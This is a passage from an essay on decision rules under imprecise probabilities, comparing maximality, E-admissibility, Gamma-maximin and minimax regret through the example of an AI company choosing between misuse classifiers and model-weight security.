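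In the coin example, Troffaes finds that an option worth a certain 2.35 is maximal even though a mix of two other bets is worth a certain 2.40, and suggests that perhaps it shouldn't count as optimal. This can't happen to an E-admissible option, because an option that is at least as good as every other under some distribution is also at least as good as any average of them under that distribution.

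How much this matters depends on whether the company can get the mix. Splitting the budget may not work, because a sixth of a weight security programme might leave the weights as easy to steal as before. A company with six similar products could instead buy weight security for one and the mixed package for the other five. If the benefits add up across products, it would average 5.83 per product.

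If the company makes only one purchase, it can combine weight security and the mixed package only by rolling a die to choose between them. The 5.83 is an average taken before the roll. After the roll, the company owns just one of the two, and some members of the committee think the general measure would have been better.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lottery like this counts. In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held an essay competition for criticisms of Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that we often can't tell whether our actions improve the long-term future. DiGiovanni compares actions by maximality. Elliott Thornley won with an essay about mixed actions, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Thornley argued that anyone who accepts the set of distributions should also prefer the right mix to an action that is never best,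 and can use this to rule actions out. One judge called the argument neat but doubted that such a person has to prefer randomizing. In comments printed in *Results*, the judge also described being best under one distribution as "a very thin form of support", because the same action may look terrible under another.

The example supports the judge's second point. E-admissibility keeps weight security, which is worth 2.5 at *p* = 0.75, when the classifiers are worth 7.5. It drops the general measure, which is never more than 1.8 below the best option. Somebody who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake could reasonably object. (The general measure also has the highest lower expectation, so it is what Gamma-maximin picks.)

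Another argument against the general measure doesn't need a die. Every member of the committee thinks that either weight security or the mixed package is better than the general measure, though they disagree about which. If the company buys the general measure, it can be sure that it passed over something better. But it can't buy "whichever of the two is better", and some members think each of them is worse than the general measure. I think the choice between the two rules depends on which of these considerations matters more, and the argument against the general measure is strongest when a company can buy a mix.

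### Which rule keeps more, and what it costs to run

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option passes interval dominance. If *X* is E-admissible, some distribution makes it at least as good as every rival, so no rival can be better than *X* under all distributions, and *X* is maximal. If *X* is maximal, then for each rival there is a distribution under which *X* is at least as good. The upper expectation of *X* is therefore at least as high as that rival's lower expectation, so *X* passes interval dominance.

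By the same theorem, a cautious choice, meaning an option with the highest lower expectation, is always maximal. It may not be E-admissible, as with the general measure. An optimistic choice, meaning an option with the highest upper expectation, is always E-admissible. In this example, the classifiers are the optimistic choice.

Under all three rules, narrowing the credal set can remove survivors but never add any. Suppose an investigation shows that *p* is at least 0.5. The mixed package is then worth at least 6, while weight security is worth at most 5 and the general measure is worth 5.7, so even interval dominance rules out those two. Maximality again rules out the stricter classifiers as well, which leaves the classifiers and the mixed package.

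Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. With more options, they agree if the company can also choose any mix of them and the credal set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Walley proved this in his 1991 book. In the example, adding mixes makes maximality rule out the general measure too, because one of the mixes beats it under every probability in the credal set.

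The condition about the boundary matters in some cases. Schervish and colleagues construct a problem with three states and three bets, in which the credal set lacks part of its boundary. One of the bets is not best under any distribution in the set, yet no mix of the other two beats it under all of them. If a single boundary distribution were added, that bet would tie for best under it and so become E-admissible. Maximality gives the same result with or without this distribution. A company is unlikely to run into this difficulty, since it can count the limits of its ranges as part of the set.

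Without mixes, the two rules give different results for some list of options whenever the credal set has more than one member, as De Bock (2020) shows in *Archimedean Choice Functions*. They may still give the same result for a given company's list.

Real credal sets often involve too many uncertain quantities to graph, so the usual tool is linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula within linear limits. For *n* options, interval dominance takes 2*n* of these calculations, a lower and an upper expectation for each option. Maximality takes *n*² − *n*, one for each ordered pair. E-admissibility takes only *n*, but each is larger because it compares an option with all of its rivals at once. Five safeguards therefore need 10, 20 and 5 calculations respectively, and a hundred need 200, 9,900 and 100.

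Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first because it takes little computation and anything it drops would also fail the other two rules. In the example this would save no work, because all five safeguards pass. Finding the best mixes is much harder and may need up to *n*! linear programs, or 120 for five safeguards. If only three of the five are E-admissible, the number falls to at most eight.

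The amount of computation is unlikely to determine which rule most companies choose. Lists of candidate safeguards are seldom long enough to make any of the rules slow to run, and gathering evidence for the credal set takes far more work than running them. Interval dominance has a practical advantage because it needs only a lower and an upper number for each safeguard. Someone whose report gives only these ranges can still use it, but can't work out which safeguards the other rules would keep.

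### The axioms behind each rule

We can also choose between the rules by asking which general principles they satisfy. De Bock starts from choices, without assuming any probabilities behind them. A choice function takes any finite list of options and returns those not rejected. Rejecting an option means being convinced that another option on the list is better, without necessarily knowing which. An option is better than another if one would pay some positive price to swap the other for it.

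De Bock calls a choice function Archimedean if it meets a few conditions. Adding the same uncertain reward to every option must leave the choices unchanged. A certain gain must be worth having, and so must any sum of things worth having. And if a swap is strictly worthwhile, it must still be worthwhile after some small enough fee. (De Bock's formal version of this last condition is more complicated, because a person may be sure that there is such a fee without knowing how small it is.)

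Two further axioms distinguish maximality from E-admissibility. A choice function is *binary* if an option survives on a list exactly when it survives against each rival alone. It is *mixing* if an option that loses when mixes of the listed options are added also loses without them. De Bock proves that an Archimedean choice function is binary exactly when it comes from applying maximality to some set of distributions, and mixing exactly when it comes from applying E-admissibility to some such set.

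A company's choice rule can't be both binary and mixing in this case. The general measure survives comparison with weight security alone and with the mixed package alone, so a binary rule must keep it when all three are available. But it loses to a mix of the other two, so a mixing rule must reject it. The only Archimedean choice functions that satisfy both axioms maximize expected value under a single probability distribution.

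This result clarifies the choice but doesn't settle it. I find it hard to see why a company should want a binary rule for its own sake, since the general measure survives each of its two comparisons because of a different member, and those members contradict each other. Mixing isn't obviously a requirement either, because it lets a mix that nobody can buy count against an available option.

### The AI pause and relative likelihood

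A different objection is that maximality ignores how likely the distributions in the set are relative to one another. It came up on the EA Forum in response to an example about pausing AI development, from DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?*. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also hold back careful developers while careless ones continue. Suppose the probability that a pause would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) is between 0.45 and 0.65. Suppose also that a pause would do as much good if it works as harm if it backfires. At 0.65, supporting the pause is best, doing nothing is second, and opposing it is worst. At 0.45, the order is reversed. No option is better than another at every probability in the range, so maximality permits all three.

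Maximality seems to waste information here, because it gives the same answer as it would for a range from 0.01 to 0.99. Three quarters of the actual range is above 0.5, and most people who gave that range would presumably say, if pressed, that a pause is more likely to help. To defend any of the options, a person only has to find one distribution that favours it over each rival, which could encourage people to look for excuses.

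The objection is right that the middle of the range has no effect on maximality. With one unknown probability, the difference between two options is largest at one end of the range and smallest at the other, so maximality gives the same verdict for the full range as for a set containing only 0.45 and 0.65. The middle can affect E-admissibility, however. If the five-safeguard company's set contained only 0.3 and 0.75, maximality would leave the same four survivors, but E-admissibility would drop the mixed package, which is best only in the middle. Still, E-admissibility doesn't take account of relative likelihood either, and it also permits all three responses to the pause, because they tie for best at 0.5.

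The range still differs from a probability of exactly 0.5, as the small-improvement test shows when applied to evidence instead of price. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter calling for a pause grows from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Someone who started at exactly 0.5 and gave the signatures any weight should now favour the pause. Someone with the range might move it to 0.46–0.66 and remain undecided.

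DiGiovanni replies that the objection assumes the person can assign weights to the distributions in the set, which the set was meant to make unnecessary. Each distribution is one way of weighing the considerations for and against a pause, and by hypothesis the person can't say which way is best. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to call some distributions likelier than others. Averaging them would hide that the person had no good reason to settle on a number. Intuitions that favour some distributions may conflict, leaving the weights as uncertain as the original probability. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because what counts as equal depends on how one measures.

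The last point is weaker in this case than it sounds. The share of the range that favours supporting the pause is 75% measured by probability, about 82% measured by the odds that the pause helps, and about 67% measured by the odds that it backfires, so it is a majority each time. The better reply is that the length of part of the range isn't evidence of anything. Someone who raises the upper limit from 0.65 to 0.7 because of one more argument hasn't thereby made every value below 0.5 less plausible.

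DiGiovanni uses the pause example for illustration and isn't confident that our beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate. He accepts that the limits of the set are vague and that other rules may give more guidance than maximality. In an exchange titled *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a commenter asks about five coins whose chances of heads are between 20% and 70%, where nothing else is known about three of them. DiGiovanni agrees that one can reasonably spread one's belief about those three evenly over the range, centred on 45%, but says questions about the distant future are different because the reasons on each side aren't symmetrical.

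For safeguards, this means that the company should use any real symmetry or measured frequency it has, which may be enough to rank some options. The reply supports imprecision only on the remaining questions, such as whether theft or misuse will be the greater danger. If the company has grounds for weighting the members of the credal set, it can use those weights to choose among the surviving options.

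DiGiovanni also argues that maximality is less permissive about ordinary goals. No plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement. He thinks the trouble with the pause comes from trying to add up all its consequences for the whole future. The problem may therefore be smaller for a company that only wants to know which safeguard will prevent more harm next year.

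### One dissenting distribution

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding 2026), which shared second place in the competition, raises an objection that doesn't depend on measuring the range. Suppose an action's expected benefit, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below zero to a million. Maximality can't rank the action above doing nothing. Slight evidence that raises the lower limit to just above zero then produces a full preference, even though much stronger evidence about the rest of the range made no difference. If the limits are vague, as DiGiovanni accepts, it is also vague whether the preference exists.

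The general measure has this problem. It survives against the mixed package only because the credal set goes down to 0.3, where it is ahead by 0.1. At the other end it is behind by 0.8. If the company had set the lower limit at 0.36, maximality would have dropped it, and few companies could explain why their evidence supports a lower limit of 0.3 rather than 0.36. E-admissibility drops the general measure with either limit, but its results can also depend on where the limit is set. It would drop weight security if the lower limit were 0.42.

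In a comment on Vinding's essay, a defender of maximality replies that a properly built credal set has no outliers. Any distribution less plausible than another should be left out. The rest belong in the set because none is more plausible than any other, and "none is more plausible" doesn't come in degrees. Vinding answers that if we can tell plausible distributions from implausible ones, it would be surprising if that were the only distinction we could make.

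The defender's reply is consistent, but it makes the set harder to construct. The company would have to decide whether the values from 0.3 to 0.35 belong in it. If it can't decide, it should say that the general measure survives only if those values are included.

Vinding would use degrees of preference instead of letting a single distribution prevent one option from ranking above another. One suggested measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The mixed package has a midpoint of 6.05 and a half-width of 0.45, while the general measure is always 5.7, so its half-width is zero. The mixed package is therefore better to degree 0.35 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.78. That seems fair for a safeguard that is better over most of the range and only slightly worse over the rest. A small change in the lower limit also changes the degree only slightly.

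With one unknown probability, the midpoint of each option's range is its expected net benefit at the middle value of *p*, which is 0.525 here. Ranking the five safeguards by midpoint therefore gives the same order as assuming *p* = 0.525, with the mixed package first and weight security last. A company that ranks them this way is relying on 0.525 even if it thinks it has no grounds for choosing that value.

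With more unknowns, adding the same consequences to two actions can reverse which one has the higher midpoint. Vinding gives an example with four extreme distributions, under which one action is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 and another is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. Their ranges are −1 to 1 and −2 to 0, so the first action has the higher midpoint. If both actions also have background consequences worth −1, −1, 1 and 1, the ranges swap and the second action has the higher midpoint, although the difference between the actions under each distribution is unchanged. This violates De Bock's condition that adding the same reward to every option should change nothing, and one of the judges thought it a serious fault. Vinding replies that this can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that an occasional reversal may be easier to accept than the veto.

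## Rules that always choose one safeguard

Maximality leaves the company with four safeguards and E-admissibility leaves it with three, but the company can afford only one. Other rules give each safeguard a single score, calculated from the whole credal set, and pick the one with the best score, so they choose a single safeguard unless there is a tie for the best score.

Gamma-maximin picks the safeguard with the highest lower expectation. (Gamma is a traditional symbol for the set of distributions.) Gamma-maximax picks the one with the highest upper expectation. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two and scores a safeguard *X* by

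*η* min *P*(*X*) + (1 − *η*) max *P*(*X*),

where the company chooses a weight *η* between 0 and 1. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information and general ambiguity attitudes*, call *η* the caution parameter. At *η* = 1 the rule is the same as Gamma-maximin, which they consider "overpessimistic", and at *η* = 0 it is the same as Gamma-maximax. They point out that Ellsberg had already suggested a compromise of this kind.

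Minimax regret compares each safeguard with the best one available. The regret of *X* under a distribution *P* is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under *P*:

max *P*(*Y*) − *P*(*X*), with the maximum taken over all options *Y*.

The rule picks the safeguard whose largest regret over the credal set is smallest. For the five safeguards, with *p* between 0.3 and 0.75, the scores are:

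| Safeguard | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Hurwicz, *η* = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers | 3 | 7.5 | 5.25 | 4 |
| B: weight security | 2.5 | 7 | 4.75 | 5 |
| C: mixed package | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.05 | 1.4 |
| D: general measure | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| E: stricter classifiers | 2.36 | 7.4 | 4.88 | 4.64 |

Gamma-maximin picks the general measure, Gamma-maximax picks the classifiers, and minimax regret picks the mixed package. The mixed package's largest regret is 1.4, at *p* = 0.3, where weight security is worth 7 and the package is worth 5.6. The Hurwicz rule also picks the mixed package for any *η* between about 0.28 and 0.89, so the company doesn't have to choose an exact degree of caution.

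Gamma-maximin's choice, the general measure, is the odd one because it isn't the best option under any distribution in the set. A company could avoid this by using Gamma-maximin only to choose among the E-admissible safeguards.

Troffaes notes that Gamma-maximin and Gamma-maximax usually select a single option even under complete ignorance. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, Gamma-maximin would still pick the general measure, and Gamma-maximax would pick the stricter classifiers. Someone who sees only the choice can't tell whether the company had good evidence or no evidence.

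Under minimax regret, options that nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the supplier withdraws both kinds of classifier. The mixed package's largest regret is still 1.4, but the general measure's falls from 1.8 to 1.3, because it is no longer compared with the classifiers, which did better at *p* = 0.75. The company would now buy the general measure, even though it would not have bought either classifier. Whether this is a fault is open to dispute. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a robust choice depends on its context and can legitimately violate the usual conditions for consistency between choices. That argument is easier to accept for a buyer who will have to justify not having bought the best product on the market.

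The result also depends on how one measures regret. Some people compare a safeguard with the best option in each state before taking expectations. The general measure then ranks first, with a largest expected regret of 4.45, compared with 4.46 for the mixed package.

### Harm removed and harm remaining

Suppose that misuse through hosted access would also do 8 million of harm that none of the five safeguards can prevent. Each safeguard removes as much harm as before, so the extra 8 seems irrelevant to the purchase. Subtracting it from every option in the hosted-access state gives:

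| Safeguard | Hosted access | Stolen weights | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers | 2 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| B: weight security | −8 | 10 | −3.5 to 4.6 |
| C: mixed package | −1 | 5 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| D: general measure | −2.3 | 5.7 | −0.3 to 3.3 |
| E: stricter classifiers | 2.2 | −1 | −0.04 to 1.4 |

Gamma-maximin now picks the classifiers, whose lower expectation is 0.6. The general measure drops from first place to fourth, behind even the stricter classifiers, which every committee member thinks are worse than the ordinary ones. Gamma-maximax also switches, from the classifiers to weight security.

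The other rules give the same results as before. Under each distribution, the background harm lowers all five expected values by 8*p*, so the differences between safeguards don't change. Maximality, E-admissibility and minimax regret use only these differences. Gamma-maximin is affected because it compares one safeguard's value at one end of the range with another's value at the other end, and the background harm is 2.4 at *p* = 0.3 but 6 at *p* = 0.75.

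A background harm much smaller than 8 million also changes the original choice. At 0.25 million, the mixed package already has a higher lower expectation than the general measure, and it keeps the lead until the background harm reaches about 7.8 million. If the 8 million came with stolen weights instead, Gamma-maximin would pick weight security, because the rule in effect favors protection against whichever state is worse overall.

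Two analysts could therefore agree on all the evidence and both use Gamma-maximin, yet recommend buying different safeguards because one counts the harm each safeguard removes and the other counts the harm that remains. De Bock's condition about adding the same reward to every option rules out this kind of disagreement.

Harm remaining seems the better measure for someone who cares about the worst case, because it measures how bad things could get. But it is hard to decide which harms to include. When misuse is the main danger, harm from other companies' models may also be greater, as may other harms that the company can't affect. The company would need estimates for all of these, whereas minimax regret and maximality need only the differences between safeguards. If the company uses Gamma-maximin anyway, it should decide what to count before it sees the scores, and check whether the other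 way of counting changes the choice.

### Reasons to choose by the worst case

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known defence of Gamma-maximin in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Two of the axioms distinguish their theory from standard expected utility theory.

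The first is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a random mix of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a person might be indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a one-third chance of winning, however many of the balls are blue, so it is reasonable to like the coin toss at least as much as either bet.

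Under the other axiom, certainty independence, mixing two options with the same sure amount doesn't change which is better. The standard theory also requires this for mixing with uncertain amounts. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker requirement allows the reversal in the company's example, because the background harm isn't a sure amount.

These axioms are plausible, but they don't show that a company with an evidence-based credal set should use Gamma-maximin. One of the other axioms is completeness, which anyone who thinks two safeguards are incomparable already rejects. Also, the set in the theorem comes from the person's preferences, and the proof doesn't show that it must contain every distribution the evidence leaves open.

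Another argument for Gamma-maximin is that a guaranteed minimum seems more valuable than a good average when a mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible. But Gamma-maximin guarantees only a minimum *expected* value. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, point out that such rules still average over outcomes and so may accept a known but severe risk. Suppose a sixth safeguard yields 7 million with probability 99% and loses 100 million with probability 1%, wherever the harm comes from. Its expected net benefit is 5.93 million, so in the original example Gamma-maximin would prefer it to the general measure's certain 5.7 million. A company that fears huge losses has to give them extra weight when calculating net benefits or use a separate measure of extreme losses.

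The argument from adversaries is stronger. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* analyses a game in which a bookie chooses a distribution from the set before the decision maker moves. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the decision maker uses the minimax rule, which is Gamma-maximin stated in terms of losses. Attackers who switch to whichever route the company protects less behave somewhat like the bookie.

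This argument also implies that the company should use the second table against attackers who want to do damage, because they care about the harm that remains. But some attackers want money and would take the easier route even if it did less damage, and some have the skills for only one route. Accidents involve no opponent who responds to safeguards. The more of the uncertainty about *p* that comes from these sources, the weaker the case for treating *p* as an opponent's move.

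### Sensitivity to the edge of the set

Gamma-maximin evaluates each option using only its worst distribution. That distribution is usually at the edge of the credal set, where the evidence is weakest. In the original example, raising the lower limit of *p* from 0.3 to 0.36 changes the choice from the general measure to the mixed package. With the background harm included, lowering the upper limit from 0.75 to 0.73 changes the choice from the classifiers to the mixed package.

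Adding one dissenting expert can make Gamma-maximin choose a safeguard that nobody on the committee, including the dissenter, ranks first. Suppose the other experts put *p* between 0.36 and 0.75, so that Gamma-maximin picks the mixed package. The dissenter puts *p* at 0.3 and would buy weight security, which is worth 7 at that value. Including the dissenter's estimate changes the choice to the general measure.

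Widening the set of distributions as a precaution makes this worse. If the set includes distributions under which every safeguard nearly fails, all the lower expectations are very low, and small differences between very bad cases determine the choice. The company might then ignore a large advantage that one safeguard has under all the more plausible distributions.

### A rule that rejects its own choices

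*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) tests decision rules by applying them to the question of which rule to use. It argues that a rule can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it recommends choosing in some other way.

Their example against Gamma-maximin uses Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones. A person will face one of two choices between bets, each with probability one half. The amounts are in pounds:

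| | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, bet 1a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| First choice, bet 1b | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Second choice, bet 2a | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Second choice, bet 2b | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

Gamma-maximin picks 1a in the first choice and 2b in the second. Suppose the person has to leave instructions before knowing which choice will come up. The instruction to take 1a in the first choice and 2b in the second has an average payoff of 5 whatever the colour of the ball (for red, half of 10 plus half of 0). The instruction to take 1b in the first and 2a in the second averages 6 whatever the colour. Gamma-maximin therefore picks the second instruction, even though it rejects both 1b and 2a when the person faces each choice separately.

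Pettigrew and colleagues note that any violation of the standard independence axiom produces a case like this. The company's background harm can provide one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the company can buy a safeguard or must instead bear a loss of 8 if harm comes through hosted access. Using Gamma-maximin, the company will plan to buy the classifiers if it decides before the toss, but will buy the general measure if it waits until it has won.

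A defender could reply that the two situations really are different. Before the toss, the classifiers partly offset the possible loss of 8. After the company has won the toss, there is no loss left to offset. This explains why the choice changes, but the company would still want to bind itself in advance to a purchase that it expects to reject later. (The same feature causes trouble when choices come one after another.)

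A defender might also say that the rule was never meant for choices between rules. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that choosing a set of instructions has the same form as an ordinary choice, so a general theory should cover it. They take more seriously the defense that nobody faces such carefully arranged bets, and they answer it with a wider result. Suppose a person has definite probabilities for which choices will come up, and these are spread so broadly that ties for best almost never occur. Then Gamma-maximin permits a set of instructions only if it amounts to maximizing expected value under one distribution in the credal set. But the choices Gamma-maximin recommends often don't fit any single distribution, as in the urn example.

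*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), an earlier draft, gives a less contrived case. The person will face two options with random payoffs in two states, and the probability of the first state can be anything from 0 up to some limit. For every limit Pettigrew tried, maximizing expected value at the midpoint of the range scored better than Gamma-maximin, even when judged by Gamma-maximin.

This is a serious objection for anyone who wants a complete theory of rational choice. It matters less to a company that uses Gamma-maximin for a single purchase, but it does apply to a company that writes a general purchasing policy, because that company is choosing instructions in this sense. E-admissibility and maximality do better on the test because, under fairly weak conditions, each permits some of the strategies that follow it, though often not all of them.

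### Experiments with worst-case agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning agents that choose by the worst case. The agents use infra-Bayesianism, a framework from AI safety research in which an agent can represent part of its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and maximize the lowest expected value across that set.

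In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The ordinary Bayesian agents start with a definite probability of being in a risky world, while the worst-case agent doesn't assign one. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in.

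| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong starting probability. It did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right one, and in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher. The test gives little evidence about more moderate Bayesians. Judging by the regret figures, pulling the higher-reward arm adds about 9.6 to regret on average when it is trapped, while avoiding it when it is harmless adds 0.4. Leaving aside what the agent could learn by experimenting, an agent that put the chance of a risky world above 4% would therefore do better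 to avoid that arm. So a single, slightly cautious probability would have given much the same protection.

In a simpler test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, sets the probabilities each time. The worst-case agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over both ranges would also take the second arm.

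Löhr and colleagues combine Gamma-maximin with a measure of extreme losses, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In one task, an agent plans a car's route from a fixed set of past observations. The short route has the better expected reward but crashes in about 27% of drives, while a longer detour is safe. An agent that maximized expected reward using point estimates always took the short route. An agent that used point estimates with the extreme-loss measure also drove into the hazard when there were few observations of it, because it estimated the risk as zero if no crashes had been recorded. The agent that used both a credal set and the extreme-loss measure never crashed.

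Both parts were necessary. The credal set kept the car off the short route while the crash rate was uncertain, and the extreme-loss measure kept it off once the rate was known. With gamma-maximin alone, the car would eventually have taken the short route, which has a higher expected reward. The same method limited extreme losses in classifying medical images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, while reducing average performance only slightly.

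These results support worst-case choice when there is a known safe option and a mistaken probability could be disastrous. The slot-machine agent can choose the lower-paying arm, which has no trap in any world, and the driving agent can take a reliable detour. A company choosing safeguards has no such option, because every safeguard might fail. The agents' sets also included the danger that the researchers had put into the task, whereas a company's set may leave out the main danger, and Gamma-maximin gives no protection against a danger outside the set.

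## Whether a single ranking claims more than the evidence supports

A company can always produce a ranked list of its five safeguards, either by picking a value for *p* or by scoring them with a rule such as minimax regret. Someone who thinks several safeguards are incomparable may call the list dishonest because the evidence doesn't support it. Someone who prefers rankings may answer that the company surely has some opinion about which safeguard is best, and that withholding it is dishonest. Both complaints can be fair because they rely on different standards of honesty.

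### Three meanings of honesty

Honesty can mean reporting what one believes, believing no more than the evidence supports, or taking care not to mislead the reader. An analyst who has no evidence that *p* is 0.6, but feels sure of it and reports it, is honest in the first sense but not the second.

A point ranking is sincere if the analyst believes the probability behind it. Often nobody believes it, as when an analyst enters 0.525 for *p* because the spreadsheet requires a value and 0.525 is the middle of the range. A report of incomparability can be insincere too. A manager who privately expects theft might call the safeguards incomparable to avoid blame for backing the wrong one.

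The ranking fails the evidence standard if there is no reason to prefer 0.525 to, say, 0.4, where weight security would come first. But calling safeguards incomparable meets this standard too easily, since a person with no opinions never goes beyond the evidence. A company should also believe no less than the evidence supports. If it called all five safeguards incomparable, it would meet the standard while ignoring its knowledge that the ordinary classifiers are better than the stricter ones over the whole range.

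Whether a report misleads depends partly on who reads it. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who gives the chance of rain as 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision and only have to decide how much. But a commenter replied that 0.5 is also a single exact number, and that the extra digits are silly because they suggest a very stable forecast. If that is the whole explanation, the friend could believe 0.50496847 and say "about half". DiGiovanni makes a related distinction in *Should you go with your best guess?*. Someone whose considered belief is 40% may write "35% to 45%" to show a lack of confidence, but that doesn't settle whether the belief itself should be a range.

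### Weight and balance of evidence

An important argument for representing beliefs as ranges of probabilities compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Nobody has tossed the other, and it could have any bias. Most people forced to give a single probability of heads would say 0.5 for both. The evidence about each coin is evenly balanced, but there is far more of it about the tossed coin. Philosophers call the amount of evidence its weight. A credal set can represent this difference, with a narrow range around 0.5 for the tossed coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the other.

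Suppose one company has investigated a hundred serious incidents, half through hosted access and half through stolen weights, and another has had none. If both set *p* at 0.5, they get the same ranking, with the mixed package first at 6 and the general measure second at 5.7. A reader can't tell from the ranking which company has evidence for it.

A single distribution can also commit a person to surprisingly specific opinions. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, discusses an example of Joyce's. Someone who considers every bias of an untossed coin equally likely must consider every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in a hundred tosses. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. This person knows nothing about the coin, yet should prefer betting $100 on fewer than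 17 heads to betting it on rolling a one.

Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence could justify a probability as precise as 17/101. Carr replies that a person can have that probability and still be uncertain whether the evidence justifies it. That is consistent, but on what Carr calls the most conservative version of the view, the person still uses 17/101 to choose bets, so the doubt would affect the choice only if it led the person to revise the number.

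Scott Sturgeon holds that "evidential precision begets attitudinal precision", and that imprecise evidence likewise calls for an imprecise attitude. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, gives a clear example of precise evidence, a coin that has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, with no pattern in the results. Elga himself argues against imprecision because of how it handles sequences of bets. Gregory Wheeler has criticized Sturgeon's matching principle. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the case for imprecision requires only that some evidence permits or demands an imprecise attitude, not that attitude and evidence always match.

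The width of a probability range is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. In an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spectator considers three tennis matches. The spectator knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better, but not which. A spectator who uses single probabilities might give the player who serves first a 0.5 chance of winning in all three. A credal set for the third match might contain only values near 0 and near 1. Its lowest and highest values would be about as far apart as those for the second match, although the spectator knows more about the third.

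### Suspending judgement

Having no opinion sometimes seems to be the sensible response to a question. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

Someone with a precise probability can't suspend judgement by refusing both sides of a bet. If one side has an expected value of *e*, the other has −*e*, so at least one is acceptable. Someone whose range for *p* is 0.3 to 0.75 can refuse both. An even-money bet of $1 on hosted access has an expected value between −$0.40 and $0.50, and the opposite bet has one between −$0.50 and $0.40, so either bet could have a negative expected value.

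Franz Huber describes a related difference with a measure of how far the evidence is silent on a proposition *X*:

1 − (lower probability of *X* + lower probability of not-*X*).

For hosted access this is 1 − (0.3 + 0.25), or 0.45. For a single distribution it is always zero, as though there were always enough evidence to settle on an exact probability.

A defender of precision can reply that spreading probability evenly over the possibilities is a way to suspend judgement. Richard Jeffrey, who was otherwise sympathetic to sets of probabilities, said he would adopt an even spread as a precise description of his own uncertainty. But there may be several ways to spread probability evenly. Suppose a company knows only that thieves will make between one and four attempts a year. An even spread over these rates gives a two-thirds probability that the rate is above two. The same information puts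 the gap between attempts at three to twelve months. An even spread over gaps gives only a one-third probability that the gap is under six months, which is the same as a rate above two.

Chandler argues that no single distribution can suspend judgement about both a quantity and its inverse, such as attempts per year and months between attempts, but that the set of all distributions over the range can. Some defenders of precise probabilities reply that the choice of scale reflects evidence about which description is more natural. That may be true for some quantities, but it is hard to see why attempts per year would be the more natural description here.

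### Groups whose members disagree

A company's report usually represents the views of several people. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a package that would prevent fraud if harm comes through hosted access and sabotage if it comes through stolen weights. Ana thinks *p*, the probability that harm comes through hosted access, is 0.9, and she values preventing the fraud at 10 million and the sabotage at 2 million. Ben thinks *p* is 0.1, and he values them at 2 million and 10 million. Each calculates an expected value of 9.2 million for the package, so both prefer it to an alternative that they agree is worth 8 million for certain. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5, and averaging their values gives 6 million for each harm. With these averages, the package is worth only 6 million and ranks below the alternative, even though Ana and Ben both prefer the package.

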